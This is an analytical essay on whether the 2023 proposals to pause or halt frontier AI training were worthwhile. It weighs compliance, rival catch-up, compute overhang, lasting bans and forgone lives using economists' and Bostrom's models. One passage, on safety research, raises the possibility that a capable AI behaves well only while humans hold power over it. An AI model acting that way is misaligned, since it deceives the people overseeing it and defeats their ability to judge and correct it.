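Aaronson considered Yudkowsky's position consistent, but he found "a few too many gaps" in the story that starts with training GPT-5 and ends with the death of all life. He could fill the gaps from imagination, but he could just as easily imagine a story in which GPT-5 leads to the world being saved from "various natural stupidities". He wrote that he lacked the "Bayescraft", or skill in weighing evidence by probability, to see why doom was obviously "1000x or 1,000,000x likelier" than rescue.

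If doom and rescue were the only possibilities, odds of 1,000 to 1 would make doom 99.9 per cent likely, and odds of a million to one would make it 99.9999 per cent likely. Yudkowsky gave Roose a figure of 99.5 per cent, which corresponds to odds of 199 to 1. Aaronson was therefore exaggerating somewhat, but he was right that Yudkowsky's confidence requires doom to be far more likely than rescue.

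A reader called Pat replied that not even Yudkowsky was claiming such ratios, and that he did not need to, because his plan would make sense at 90/10 "or even 50/50". Pat is right about the threshold under a wide range of assumptions, so someone can think Yudkowsky wildly overconfident and still support the halt. At even odds of extinction, the example plan only has to remove 6 per cent of the risk to be worthwhile.

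Pat gave even odds between doom and every other outcome, while Aaronson gave even odds between doom and rescue. Most imaginable outcomes of GPT-5 involve neither doom nor rescue. If each has a 1 per cent chance, they are equally likely, but the probability of doom is 1 per cent, not the 50 per cent that Pat's odds imply.

The value of a rescue by AI also matters. Suppose AI is as likely to kill everyone as it is to prevent some other disaster that would have killed everyone. A permanent halt then removes as much protection as danger and leaves the total risk of extinction unchanged, so it would not justify any added risk of war, whether the two chances are 1 per cent or 50. Pat's reply works if the rescue would do much less good than the doom would do harm, or if people can delay the rescue without losing it. Aaronson did not say how much good the rescue in his story would do, and "natural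 stupidities" could cover anything from bad government to nuclear war.

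## How likely a pause was to reduce the risk

The examples so far have assumed what share of the danger a pause or halt would remove. Several things have to go right before stopping training makes anyone safer, and neither text gives the probability of any of them.

### Five conditions

For a pause to reduce the risk, laboratories or governments had to adopt it, and the developers who could train dangerous systems had to comply. It had to stop training that would otherwise have gone ahead, and people had to use the time to make later systems safer. Its side effects also had to add less risk than the safety work removed.

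| Condition | Future of Life Institute | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Laboratories agree, or governments step in | He did not expect it |
| Compliance | Very few laboratories can train at this scale, and they would like a pause themselves | Chip tracking and, at the limit, force |
| Training stops | Laboratories are in a "dangerous race" to larger models | Certain, if the large clusters shut down |
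| Safety progress | Shared protocols, and momentum for work that takes longer | Perhaps thirty years of research |
| Side effects | Six months is too short for others to catch up | Some risk of nuclear war, which he accepted |

Let a be the probability of adoption, c the probability that everyone who matters then complies, b the probability that the pause stops training that would have happened, and s the share of the risk that the extra safety work removes. If p₀ is the probability of catastrophe without a pause, and h is the risk that side effects add once a pause begins, then

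risk reduction = a × (c × b × s × p₀ − h).

Suppose, for illustration, that a pause has a 10 per cent chance of being adopted, a 50 per cent chance of compliance and a 40 per cent chance of stopping some training. Suppose also that the safety work removes 5 per cent of the risk, and that catastrophe is 10 per cent likely without a pause. Leaving out side effects, the risk falls by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.01 percentage points. This is only a thousandth of the original risk, even though none of the assumed figures is tiny.

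The low chance of adoption matters less than it seems, because a pause that nobody adopts does almost no harm. A government deciding whether to adopt one should therefore leave out a, the chance of adoption, which raises the reduction to 0.1 points. That is ten times the break-even reduction in the earlier invented example, where a catastrophe was 10,000 times as bad as the harm from a pause. Roughly the same applies to b, since a pause that stops no training delays no progress. Compliance is different, because if only the careful developers stop, their work is delayed and the danger remains.

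Side effects matter most. If a pause had a 5 per cent chance of backfiring and adding 2 points to the risk, that alone would cancel the 0.1-point gain. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 95 per cent would calculate a gain of 0.95 points from the same chain and could tolerate a much larger danger of backfiring. But several of the side effects would be worse if AI is that dangerous.

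### Laboratories and states

The Future of Life Institute believed that the laboratories wanted to pause but felt pressure from competitors to keep going, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. If so, each laboratory needed only an assurance that the others would pause too. No pause followed, which may mean that the institute misjudged what the laboratories wanted, or that nobody could provide that assurance.

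It is harder to ensure that states comply with a pause. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire (Guest Post)*, the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that each country could gain enormous wealth and military power by refusing to sign a pause agreement, or by signing it and continuing AI development in secret. She thought the ban on chemical weapons was a poor precedent because advanced AI would be far more useful than chemical weapons.

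Belrose wrote for a debate on pausing AI that Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism hosted in September 2023. Another participant, David Manheim, pointed out that most arms treaties do some good without working perfectly, and that nuclear weapons would have spread further without them. He also cited the bans on human cloning and on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. By the end he thought a full moratorium would be harder to get than he had argued, but not close to impossible.

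Scott Alexander, who summarised the debate, pointed out that the prediction that China will never agree is no reason not to try, because a government can open negotiations and sign only if enough other countries do. A conditional pause like this is less likely to be adopted than an unconditional one, but more likely to be followed if it is adopted. That trade-off is good for supporters, since a failed negotiation does little harm.

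A country could still sign a pause agreement and then cheat. When Alexander later defended a mutual pause between the United States and China on his blog, one reader expected China to spend the pause building chip factories. Another thought both governments would plan to cheat and so would deliberately negotiate weak inspections. A third answered that even a treaty both sides secretly broke would slow AI development, because it would remove the commercial incentive and the constant testing by the public. But safety researchers outside government would then lose access to the newest systems, so safety work might slow even more than development.

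### Whether there was training to stop

According to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, an earlier version of the pause letter stated that OpenAI was already training GPT-5. "We are not, and won't for some time," he said at an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 13 April 2023, as Gizmodo reported, and he called the letter "sort of silly" in that respect.

If "some time" meant more than six months, a six-month pause would not have stopped any GPT-5 run at OpenAI. Most participants in the 2023 debate seem to have expected something similar. Alexander reported a common view that the companies needed more than six months to prepare for their next big run, so a short pause would be useless. Under the letter's terms, they could have kept preparing during the pause and started a run planned for the seventh month on schedule.

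Altman had an interest in dismissing the letter, and he spoke only for OpenAI, but later events give him some support. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, published in June 2024, the economist Joshua Gans (2024) noted that no AI significantly more powerful than GPT-4 had come out, even though there had been no discernible pause. Altman said that OpenAI had waited six months after training GPT-4 before making it public (SiliconANGLE, 2023). If other models had the same lag, a much stronger one that finished training before December 2023 would have been out by June 2024. A pause of exactly six months would have ended around the end of September 2023, so it would probably have kept few such training runs from finishing, though it could have delayed some that were under way.

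Altman also complained that the letter left out safety issues with other things OpenAI was doing "on top of GPT-4", according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman*. A pause on training would not have addressed those issues.

### Why six months?

Aaronson asked the signatories, "Why six months? Why not six weeks or six years?" The institute never derived the figure from an estimate of how long any of the work would take.

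One of his readers preferred a pause of eighteen months, which would give a government time to write sensible rules but still force it to hurry. The reader expected a government to miss a shorter deadline, extend it, and then find it easy to extend again. Another reader doubted that American politicians would do anything productive during a pause, and imagined a congressional committee turning the subject into a partisan spectacle.

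On LessWrong, a user who declined to sign the letter worried that signing would seem to imply that people could find adequate safety protocols in six months. If the companies paused, agreed on some protocols and declared them safe beyond a reasonable doubt, a signatory who then objected that no adequate protocols existed would look dishonest. Someone replied that the letter asks for "at least" six months, so a person who thinks no such protocols exist can read it as a call for an indefinite pause. The first user accepted the correction but still did not sign, mainly because of the threat to bring in governments.

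The correction supports the signatories' honesty but makes the pause harder to justify. Anyone who reads the letter as a call for exactly six months must think that useful protocols were likely in that time. Relying on "at least" removes the need for that belief, but it means weighing the downsides of a pause that may last for years.

Rules of the kind the institute wanted have taken years. California's frontier AI law, which requires developers to publish their safety frameworks, took effect in January 2026, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). That was 33 months after the date on the letter. Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, and these begin in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The institute had wanted outside experts to audit its protocols, and the Illinois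 audits will start at least 57 months after the letter.

Legislators passed these laws while AI training continued, so the dates do not show how long the work would have taken during a pause. A pause might have made the subject more urgent, as the institute hoped, or less urgent. Voluntary rules can also come sooner than laws. The biologists who agreed on rules at Asilomar in 1975 had begun their moratorium only the year before, but their profession was fairly small and they were not competing for billions of dollars.

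In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky estimates that the safety work would take thirty years or more, at least sixty times as long as the six-month pause. The pause would still save everyone if researchers would otherwise have finished less than six months too late.

Suppose researchers are equally likely to solve the problem at any time in the next sixty years, so the chance that they solve it in any given half-year is 1 in 120. If superhuman AI would arrive during that period and kill everyone unless the problem was solved, a six-month delay would lower the probability of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points. That is eighty times the break-even reduction of 0.01 points, and it is consistent with Yudkowsky's view, in TIME, that the six-month moratorium was "an improvement on the margin". The delay would still leave almost all of the danger in place, as Yudkowsky complained.

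The calculation works only if a six-month pause delays superhuman AI by six months. If there was no training to stop, or if companies could make up the lost time afterwards, the delay and the gain would both be smaller.

### Kinds of pause

Alexander sorted the positions in the 2023 debate into five groups.

| Kind | What happens | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Simple pause | Companies stop for six months or somewhat longer | Little to stop, and the old situation returns afterwards |
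| Surgical pause | The leading laboratories stop just before AI becomes dangerous, for as long as their lead allows | Nobody may know when that is, or how long the lead is |
| Regulatory pause | Companies stop until an agency is ready to test new frontier models | An AI might deceive the testers, or be dangerous even during the test |
| Total stop | Nobody trains frontier models | Countries that refuse, better algorithms and better chips |
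| No pause | Development continues | Safety research has to keep up |

The halt call was for a total stop. The pause letter proposed a simple pause, in the hope that it would turn into a regulatory one. Alexander wrote that the organisers could find nobody to argue for a simple pause, though many of the participants had signed the letter. He thought they had signed it as a compromise, to show support for one of the stronger or more precise positions behind it.

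Holly Elmore, who was organising protests for a pause, thought he had relied too much on opponents' views in distinguishing simple pauses from regulatory ones. She said campaigners like her mostly wanted a long pause, during which researchers might solve alignment or governments might write effective rules. If neither happened, people would at least stay alive in the meantime.

A surgical pause has better odds of reducing the risk because it comes when there is dangerous training to stop and when researchers have the most relevant systems to study. In Alexander's example, the West is on the verge of dangerous AI and China is two years behind, so the best pause would last just under two years. A reader objected that if the system would kill everyone, the pause should last as long as it takes to make the system safe, whatever China does. The objection is right if the danger is close to certain,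 but if careful work can only lower the danger from, say, 20 per cent to 10, it matters who finishes first.

In the Effective Altruism Forum comments on *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, supporters described a short national pause as a stop-gap that would lead to stronger international rules. Belrose replied that calling it a stop-gap did not mean the rules would follow, and asked whether the pause would be worse than nothing if they didn't. A supporter therefore also needs to estimate how likely a pause is to lead to those rules.

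### Rivals catch up

If one developer stops and another continues, the gap between them closes. Alexander added that the companies most concerned about safety are the most likely to obey, so a badly enforced pause holds back the wrong ones. Belrose expected the least careful researchers to join laboratories based in countries without a pause, perhaps working remotely, and expected some companies to train models abroad in secret.

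The Future of Life Institute replied that six months is "not long enough" for others to catch up, and that nobody wins by building an AI they cannot control. Whether six months is long enough depends on the size of the lead. If both ignored the pause, a country two years behind would still be eighteen months behind when it ended, but a company three months behind would be three months ahead.

Letting rivals catch up adds risk only to the extent that the new leader is less careful. Suppose a pause makes it 5 percentage points more likely that a careless developer builds the decisive system, and that such a system has a 20 per cent chance of causing catastrophe instead of 10. The added risk is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 percentage points, five times the gain in the illustrative chain. For someone like Yudkowsky, who expects the same disaster whoever builds the system, the added risk is close to zero,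 which helps to explain why the people most afraid of AI are the least worried about losing a race.

### Computing power builds up

Engineers can keep designing better chips during a pause on training, and companies can use all the accumulated improvement at once when the pause ends. Belrose feared that the next system would then be far more capable than any that people had tested. She thought almost all the risk from misaligned AI lies in sudden jumps in capability. She considered gradual progress much safer, because researchers can find faults in each generation and use well-tested models to help align the next.

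The size of the jump depends on the length of the pause. Belrose cited a doubling in computation per dollar every two and a half years, which multiplies it by 16 in ten years and by 256 in twenty, but adds only about 15 per cent in six months. Algorithms also improve, and in the same debate the researcher Matthew Barnett cited an estimate that the computation needed for a given result in computer vision halves about every nine months. Together these rates would let a company get about 1.8 times as much out of a fixed budget after half a year.

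Alexander applied this objection to a six-month pause and wrote of "one giant jump" at the end. On these figures the jump would be modest, and most of the improvement would have come without a pause. The objection is much stronger against a thirty-year halt, during which chips alone would improve about 4,000-fold.

Yudkowsky's proposal partly answers this objection, since he wanted to shut down the large clusters and keep lowering the cap on computing power for training. Other supporters would lift a long pause in stages. Belrose replied that the computing power companies could legally use would still grow faster during those stages than it would have without a pause, and she doubted that politicians would keep to a careful schedule.

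### Safety researchers without new models

Belrose also thought that a pause would damage safety research itself. Researchers learn by trying a method on a real system, seeing what goes wrong and correcting it, and a pause would confine them to models no stronger than GPT-4. She treated the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020 as a natural experiment. Alignment researchers then had nothing resembling a general AI to study, so they relied on theory and philosophical argument, and she judged most of that work useless or misleading. The methods that made chatbots follow instructions came from work on large models.

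The comparison with 2020 exaggerates what researchers would lose, because during the pause they would have had a system like GPT-4 to study, which they lacked in 2020. The few alignment researchers Alexander asked told him that they still had plenty of work to do on GPT-4. Aaronson's friend in academic AI had the opposite complaint to Belrose's, that new models arrived too fast for anyone to finish studying the old ones. Others thought GPT-4's good behaviour might be weak evidence of how a more capable AI would behave, because such an AI could learn to behave well only for as long as people had power over it. If so, access to more models of the same kind would help less than Belrose expected.

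Her argument is more persuasive about when to pause. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues that safety researchers have to guess which algorithms will matter until an AI system with general human-level ability exists. After that, they can examine the system itself, look for ways it fails while slowly increasing its abilities, and use it to speed up their work. He expects safety work to progress very rapidly for some weeks or months at that stage, then fairly fast for about a year, before reaching diminishing returns.

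These are assumptions rather than measurements, but they favour a short pause late in development, which has the best outcome in many of his scenarios. They count against stopping in March 2023, unless GPT-4's successor might have been the dangerous system. Yudkowsky would still object to a late pause, because it depends on studying the system safely before anyone knows how to control it.

### A temporary ban that stays

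Barnett was undecided about a brief pause, but feared it would not stay brief. He estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance that society would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years through legal restrictions with no fixed end date.

He saw three ways this could happen. Governments might pass an indefinite ban, as many have for human cloning. They might extend a temporary one. Germany's suspension of nuclear power after the Fukushima accident in 2011 was meant to last three months and became part of a plan to close every plant. Or they might write rules so strict that they amount to a ban, which he thought had happened to new nuclear plants in the United States.

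The Future of Life Institute had cited the bans on human cloning and inheritable changes to human genes as precedents, and those bans are still in place in many countries. Barnett expected an AI pause to remain in place too, because nobody knows how to prove that an advanced AI is safe. He also thought governments would become more afraid to end the pause the longer it lasted, because computing power would keep building up. He did list two moratoriums that ended, one on recombinant DNA and a 2014 moratorium on research that makes viruses more dangerous.

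The range of 10 to 50 per cent covers every route to a long ban, including those that could happen without the pause letter. An opponent who uses the range against the letter has to estimate how much a six-month pause would raise the chance of a long ban. Even a small increase could matter. If an indefinite ban did a hundred times as much harm as a six-month pause, a pause that made such a ban 5 percentage points more likely would have about six times the expected harm of one that was sure to end on time.

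Barnett then argued that a long ban would need something like a world government, because training gets cheaper every year and a country that broke the ban could become richer than the rest of the world combined. He compared such a country to tax havens, which survive although most governments would like to close them. He calculated that even if an international ban made chips ten times as expensive, ordinary progress might bring the price back down within about a decade. To prevent cheap training everywhere, the authorities would have to monitor what people did with their computers and restrict the sharing of ideas.

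Another participant, Zach Stein-Perlman, replied that states would give up the pause before they accepted a global police state. Alexander agreed that treaties usually fail because they go unsigned or don't work, but he was less sure that a pause would end, since California had made building houses almost impossible without anyone planning it. Manheim wanted the restrictions on dangerous systems to last indefinitely, with exceptions for any that people could show to be safe.

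Belrose argued that a global pause was very unlikely and that, if it happened, it would do harm because of the power needed to enforce it. These objections are consistent, but the first weakens the second. The less likely a lasting global pause is, the less its danger of tyranny should weigh against asking for a short pause.

### Harm from asking

Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Some of these harms would arise only if a pause happened. A pause might exempt national security and so move AI work into the armed forces, with more secrecy and more interest in destructive uses. It might cause a recession and make people more hostile to one another. It might also leave the world facing other dangers, including misuse of existing AI, for longer without better systems to help.

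Other harms could happen even if nobody pauses. If people warn of disaster and none comes, the public may stop listening to them. Talk of AI's strategic importance may intensify competition between states, and AI companies may band together and sideline safety researchers. These harms matter more in deciding whether to sign a letter with little chance of success, because they do not depend on a, the chance of adoption. Bostrom allows that a failed campaign could also help, for example by making increased funding for safety research look like a moderate alternative.

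He gives no probabilities for any of the fourteen, so the length of the list shows little about the total. There is now some evidence on the loss of credibility. The letter failed and no catastrophe followed, but leading AI executives still backed a coordinated slowdown in September 2026. Improvements in AI may have outweighed any damage to credibility.

### Waiting to learn

A pause can reduce the risk without making any system safer, if people learn during it which systems are dangerous. Suppose that a new system will bring a benefit of 20 if it is safe and an irreversible loss of 100 if it is not, and that there is a 10 per cent chance it is not. Going ahead at once has an expected value of 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8. Now suppose that a pause costs 1, and that tests during the pause would expose a dangerous system with probability t, after which people would abandon it. The expected value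 becomes

18 − 10 × (1 − t) − 1 = 7 + 10t.

This is more than 8 if t is above 0.1, so tests that catch only slightly more than one dangerous system in ten would justify the pause, even though the system is probably safe and worth building on average.

The result depends on the harm being irreversible. If people could undo nine-tenths of the harm once they noticed it, the loss would be 10 instead of 100. Going ahead would then be worth 17, and the pause would match that only if the test were perfect.

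Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, worked out a fuller version. Acemoglu had signed the pause letter. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If the disaster comes, some sectors cannot switch back. A sector should adopt the new technology when

yearly gain > μ × λ × η × (lasting loss from being unable to switch back).

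Here μ is the current probability that the technology is disastrous, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would appear if the technology is disastrous, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. If η is zero, any gain justifies adoption.

In the main example, μ starts at 20 per cent, η is one half and λ is 0.05, which means an average wait of 20 years for the disaster. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so sectors should adopt the new technology gradually, beginning with those where misuse would do the least damage. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8 per cent. A faster-growing technology should spread more slowly because its potential for harm grows with its abilities.

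The model supports caution at a fairly modest probability of disaster, but it gives little support to a six-month stop. The odds of disaster in the model fall by about 5 per cent a year, so waiting six months lowers the probability only from 20 to 19.6 per cent, and lowering it to about 8 per cent takes twenty years. Acemoglu and Lensman were also studying how fast businesses should adopt a technology, not whether laboratories should train new models.

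The 2023 calls for a pause assumed that people learn about the danger as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that learning depends on use. In his two-period model, people can discover harm in the first period only by using AI, and wider use makes discovery more likely, so waiting without using it reveals nothing.

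Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period and, if it is harmful, damage of 4, and that the second period counts for 0.9 as much as the first. Someone who ignored learning would adopt AI only if the probability of harm was below 1/4. If people can stop using it once they see the harm, full adoption pays when

1 − 4μ + 0.9 × (1 − μ) > 0,

which means at any probability below about 39 per cent. (The general formula in Gans's draft has a minus sign where his own equations give a plus, and would put this limit too high.) Early use is worth an expected loss because of what it teaches. If people cannot stop, immediate full adoption is best only below about 15 per cent. At 20 per cent the best start is about two-thirds of full adoption, still far faster than in Acemoglu and Lensman's example.

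Gans was considering harms such as misinformation, lost jobs and cyberattacks, which people can often observe on a small scale and respond to. He prefers limited experiments to a pause for these harms. His argument does not apply to extinction, because the first clear sign of that danger might come too late to act on. Researchers have to detect it in the laboratory, if they can detect it at all, and the institute tried to make this possible with its plan for experts to develop and audit safety protocols during the pause.

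Bostrom also models safety tests, and observes that their value depends on whether the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results. In the example above, t is therefore the chance that a test reveals the danger multiplied by the chance that the laboratory then abandons the system. If the laboratory would go ahead whatever the results, t is zero even if its tests are good.

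## What a pause or halt would have cost in forgone benefits

If AI development stops, people lose whatever good the delayed systems would have done in the meantime. Neither the Future of Life Institute nor Yudkowsky put a value on that loss. Others have since tried, mostly by estimating how many deaths advanced AI might prevent.

### How the two texts treated the cost

The institute thought people would lose little during a pause because they would still have the promised "long AI summer" with existing systems. This was plausible in March 2023, when most organisations had not yet worked out how to use GPT-4. The institute also assumed that a pause would only postpone the benefits of later systems. But a six-month delay matters far more for a cure for cancer than for a better writing assistant, because people who die during the wait never receive the cure.

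The only benefit Yudkowsky considered was the one behind his exemption for biology, an exemption he was ready to drop. He had a consistent reason for giving benefits so little attention. If p is the probability that AI kills everyone, the benefits arrive only with probability 1 − p. Someone who puts p at 99.5 per cent therefore expects a halt to forgo 0.5 per cent of what safe AI would bring, while someone who puts it at 10 per cent expects it to forgo 90 per cent. A difference of a factor of about ten in their estimates of the danger produces a difference of a factor of 180 in their estimates of the forgone benefits.

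Some people who worried about AI openly discussed the benefits that could be lost by pausing. In *The costs of caution*, Cotra and Piper wrote that AI-driven progress could save countless lives and make everyone far healthier and wealthier. They thought the hopes and fears about AI rest on the same belief, that people may be able to build minds that can do everything humans do and much more. If so, anyone who expects AI to be powerful enough to end the world should also expect it to be powerful enough to cure diseases.

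Piper (2023) took the cost of delay seriously but still supported delay. In *Is it time for a pause?*, she wrote in April 2023 that she would slow AI development "starting now" and slow it further later on. She thought the most important time to pause was just before training a model that could make humans entirely obsolete.

Readers of *The costs of caution* on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that many of the benefits people hope for do not come from large language models, so a pause on those models need not delay them. That supports Yudkowsky's exemption for biology. But the discussion also included a warning that an AI as good with viral genomes as GPT-4 is with language would already threaten civilisation. An exemption for biology might therefore preserve AI's most valuable benefits but also allow one of its worst dangers. Another reader doubted that the benefits would reach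 the people who need them most, since many people already die of curable diseases because they cannot pay for treatment.

### Six months of deaths

About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, according to Bostrom. In half a year that comes to about 31 million people, or 0.38 per cent of humanity. Suppose that advanced AI would have prevented all these deaths, and that a pause delays it by six months. Extinction would kill all 8.1 billion people, so the break-even reduction, the cost divided by the loss, is

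31 million / 8.1 billion = 0.38 percentage points.

How demanding this is depends on how large the risk was to begin with.

| Probability of catastrophe without a pause | Share of that risk the pause must remove |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 0.8 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 1.9 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 3.8 per cent |
| 3 per cent | 13 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 38 per cent |
| 0.38 per cent | All of it |

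The 3 per cent in the table is the median estimate of the AI experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament, and the 0.38 per cent is the median of the forecasters with strong records. On this calculation, those forecasters could support the pause only if it removed the entire risk. Someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent could support it if it removed a much smaller share. The earlier example assumed that six months of safety work would remove 5 per cent of a 10 per cent risk, or 0.5 percentage points, which is just enough to justify the pause.

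The figure of 0.38 points is an upper bound on the loss of life from a pause, because it assumes that AI would prevent every death, including those from accidents and violence. Even in Bostrom's optimistic scenario, in which everybody has the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 3 million people would still die in half a year. The figure also assumes that the pause would delay the life-saving AI by the full six months. The delay would be shorter if there was no training to stop or if the companies caught up afterwards.

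AI might also never have brought such cures. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that AI would end death should expect the delay to result in about 3 million deaths, which lowers the break-even reduction to 0.04 percentage points.

Counting deaths also treats the death of a 90-year-old as equal to that of a child. That is reasonable if AI would give both centuries of youth and good health. If AI only cured today's diseases, most people it saved would be old and gain fewer years than the average person would lose through extinction. If they gained 10 years each and the average person lost 40 through extinction, the break-even reduction in extinction risk would be about 0.1 percentage points.

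A slow rollout of the cures would not reduce the number of deaths caused by a six-month pause. If clinical trials and manufacturing take ten years, the pause still delays the whole schedule by six months. About as many people die because of the delay as with a fast rollout, but they die later.

The 0.38 points cover only deaths, so the total loss from a pause could be greater. They leave out illness, poverty, slower economic growth, any protection that advanced AI would give against pandemics or war, and the chance that a short pause becomes a permanent ban. But they also leave out the people who would never be born if humanity died out, and counting those people would make the break-even reduction smaller.

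### Wealth, and the choice between now and never

The loss from an indefinite halt could be far greater than six months of deaths, because the world might never get the technology. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) compared using advanced AI immediately with never using it. He calculated an acceptable-risk cutoff, the highest probability of extinction at which using AI is still the better choice. His comparison tests the halt call if the halt never ends, but it is a poor test of the pause letter because the world can still have the benefits after a six-month pause.

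In Jones's main example, consumption per person grows by 2 per cent a year without AI, and 1 per cent of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100. With AI, consumption grows by 10 per cent a year, but there is a one-off probability δ that everyone dies when people start using it. Call total welfare U₀ without AI and U₁ with AI that turns out safe. Using AI is better when (1 − δ) × U₁ is greater than U₀, so the cutoff is

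δ* = 1 − U₀ / U₁.

The benefits forgone in a pause or halt depend mainly on how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. Economists describe this with a number called risk aversion, γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. If γ is 2 or more, welfare has an upper limit, however much people consume.

Jones set the scale using the value that Americans put on their lives. A typical figure is $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left, or $250,000 for each year, which is about six times average consumption. If γ is 2 and today's consumption counts as 1, welfare in a year is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption. Welfare is therefore 6 today and 6.9 at ten times today's consumption, and it never exceeds 7 however much consumption grows.

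Adding up all future years, with a yearly discount of 2 per cent for impatience and mortality together, gives

U₀ = 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 325

U₁ = 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 341.7.

Growth five times as fast makes people enormously richer but raises total welfare by only about 5 per cent, from 325 to 341.7. It is therefore worth at most a 4.9 per cent risk of losing everything (1 − 325/341.7).

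| Risk aversion (γ) | Cutoff if AI only speeds up growth | Cutoff if AI also halves mortality |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35 per cent | 57 per cent |
| 2 | 4.9 per cent | 29 per cent |
| 3 | 1.9 per cent | 26.5 per cent |

When welfare has a ceiling, even if AI made everyone infinitely rich at once, the cutoff would rise only to 7.1 per cent at a risk aversion of 2, and to 2.6 per cent at 3.

The last column is much higher because lower mortality adds years of life, which are also what extinction takes away. Wealth can raise the value of a year only from 6 to 7, but a person who lives for 200 years instead of 100 has twice as many years worth at least 6. If AI cuts yearly mortality from 1 per cent to 0.5, the discount rate falls to 1.5 per cent, U₁ rises to about 458, and the cutoff is 29 per cent.

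Several prominent signatories gave estimates of the risk that fall between these cutoffs. At a risk aversion of 2, someone who shares Bengio's estimate of about 20 per cent should prefer never to use AI that brings only wealth, but should use it if it also doubles lifespans. Tegmark's 50 per cent is above every cutoff in the table except 57 per cent. Yudkowsky's near-certainty is above all of them, so he can take the benefits into account and still support a halt. An opponent of the halt who puts the risk at 10 per cent must either have low risk aversion or believe that AI will make people live much longer.

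Jones also tried a simpler model in which the danger continues for as long as people use the AI. They should stop when the value of a year of life, measured as a multiple of yearly consumption, reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. With 10 per cent growth and a 1 per cent risk, that threshold is 10, and the value of a year of life starts at 6. If γ is 1, people should use the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times as rich. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 per cent richer and have run a 4 per cent risk. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, they should never start. The decision can therefore depend on whether the yearly risk is 1 or 2 per cent. Nobody knows how to measure that difference, and Jones said he had made up both figures.

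He did not include the option of waiting for AI to become safer, though he noted that waiting might be best. A six-month delay is easy to add to his equations. If AI only speeds up growth, the delay breaks even when it reduces the risk by about 0.35, 0.10 or 0.06 points, for risk aversion of about 1, 2 or 3 respectively. If AI also halves mortality, the figures are about 0.56, 0.33 and 0.29 points. These are close to the 0.38 points from counting deaths, so the pause proposed in the letter would have been a fairly small sacrifice even on generous assumptions about AI.

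### Bostrom's surgery analogy

Bostrom began with the same choice between now and never but counted only years of life. People alive today have an average of about 40 years left. If AI gave everybody the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year, they could expect to live for another 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

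(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97 per cent.

The cutoff is so high because the calculation assumes that AI would give people 1,400 more years of life. If AI added only 20 years to each life, the cutoff would be 33 per cent. The assumption that 1,400 years are worth 35 times as much as 40 matters less. Most people would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it immediately, which suggests that they value later years less. When Bostrom accounts for this with a typical measure from health economics, the cutoff falls only to about 93 per cent.

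Other writers have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom finds that misleading, because someone who declines to play is safe. He prefers to compare humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die in surgery but will die within months without it. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies, and Bostrom replied that everyone will also die if nobody builds it.

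That reply depends on leaving out future generations. Without superintelligence, people alive today would still die, but their children and grandchildren would carry on, whereas extinction would end humanity. Bostrom deliberately restricted the paper to existing people so that he could study one part of a complicated question at a time. In 2003 he had shown that, if future people count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it makes extinction less likely. He also told readers on LessWrong that he did not mean the 97 per cent as an acceptable level of risk. He had picked the 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily, to show that superintelligence could raise life expectancy even if it was very dangerous.

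### How long to wait

Bostrom's timing model allows for delaying the launch of AI while safety work continues, so it is a better test of the pause letter than any comparison between launching now and never launching. In the model, safety work lowers the risk of catastrophe by a fixed proportion each year, while people go on dying of other causes. The best time to launch is when another year of safety work would save only as many lives as would be lost by waiting. The table gives some of the waiting times from the simplest version of the model.

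| Yearly fall in the risk | Initial risk 5 per cent | 20 per cent | 50 per cent | 95 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | No wait | No wait | No wait | 31 years |
| 10 per cent | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50 per cent | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90 per cent | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2 years |

(The 31 years correct a slip in the original, which has 14.3. A LessWrong reader found it by recalculating the table.)

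Most of the waits in Bostrom's model are shorter than ten years. Fast safety work soon lowers the risk enough to go ahead, and very slow safety work lowers it too slowly to justify much of a wait. The longest waits come when the risk is very high and falls slowly, which is what Yudkowsky believed in 2023. At an initial risk of 99 per cent that falls by 1 per cent a year, the wait is more than 35 years. The model therefore supports a halt of several decades for anyone who accepts Yudkowsky's view of the danger, even if they care only about people alive today.

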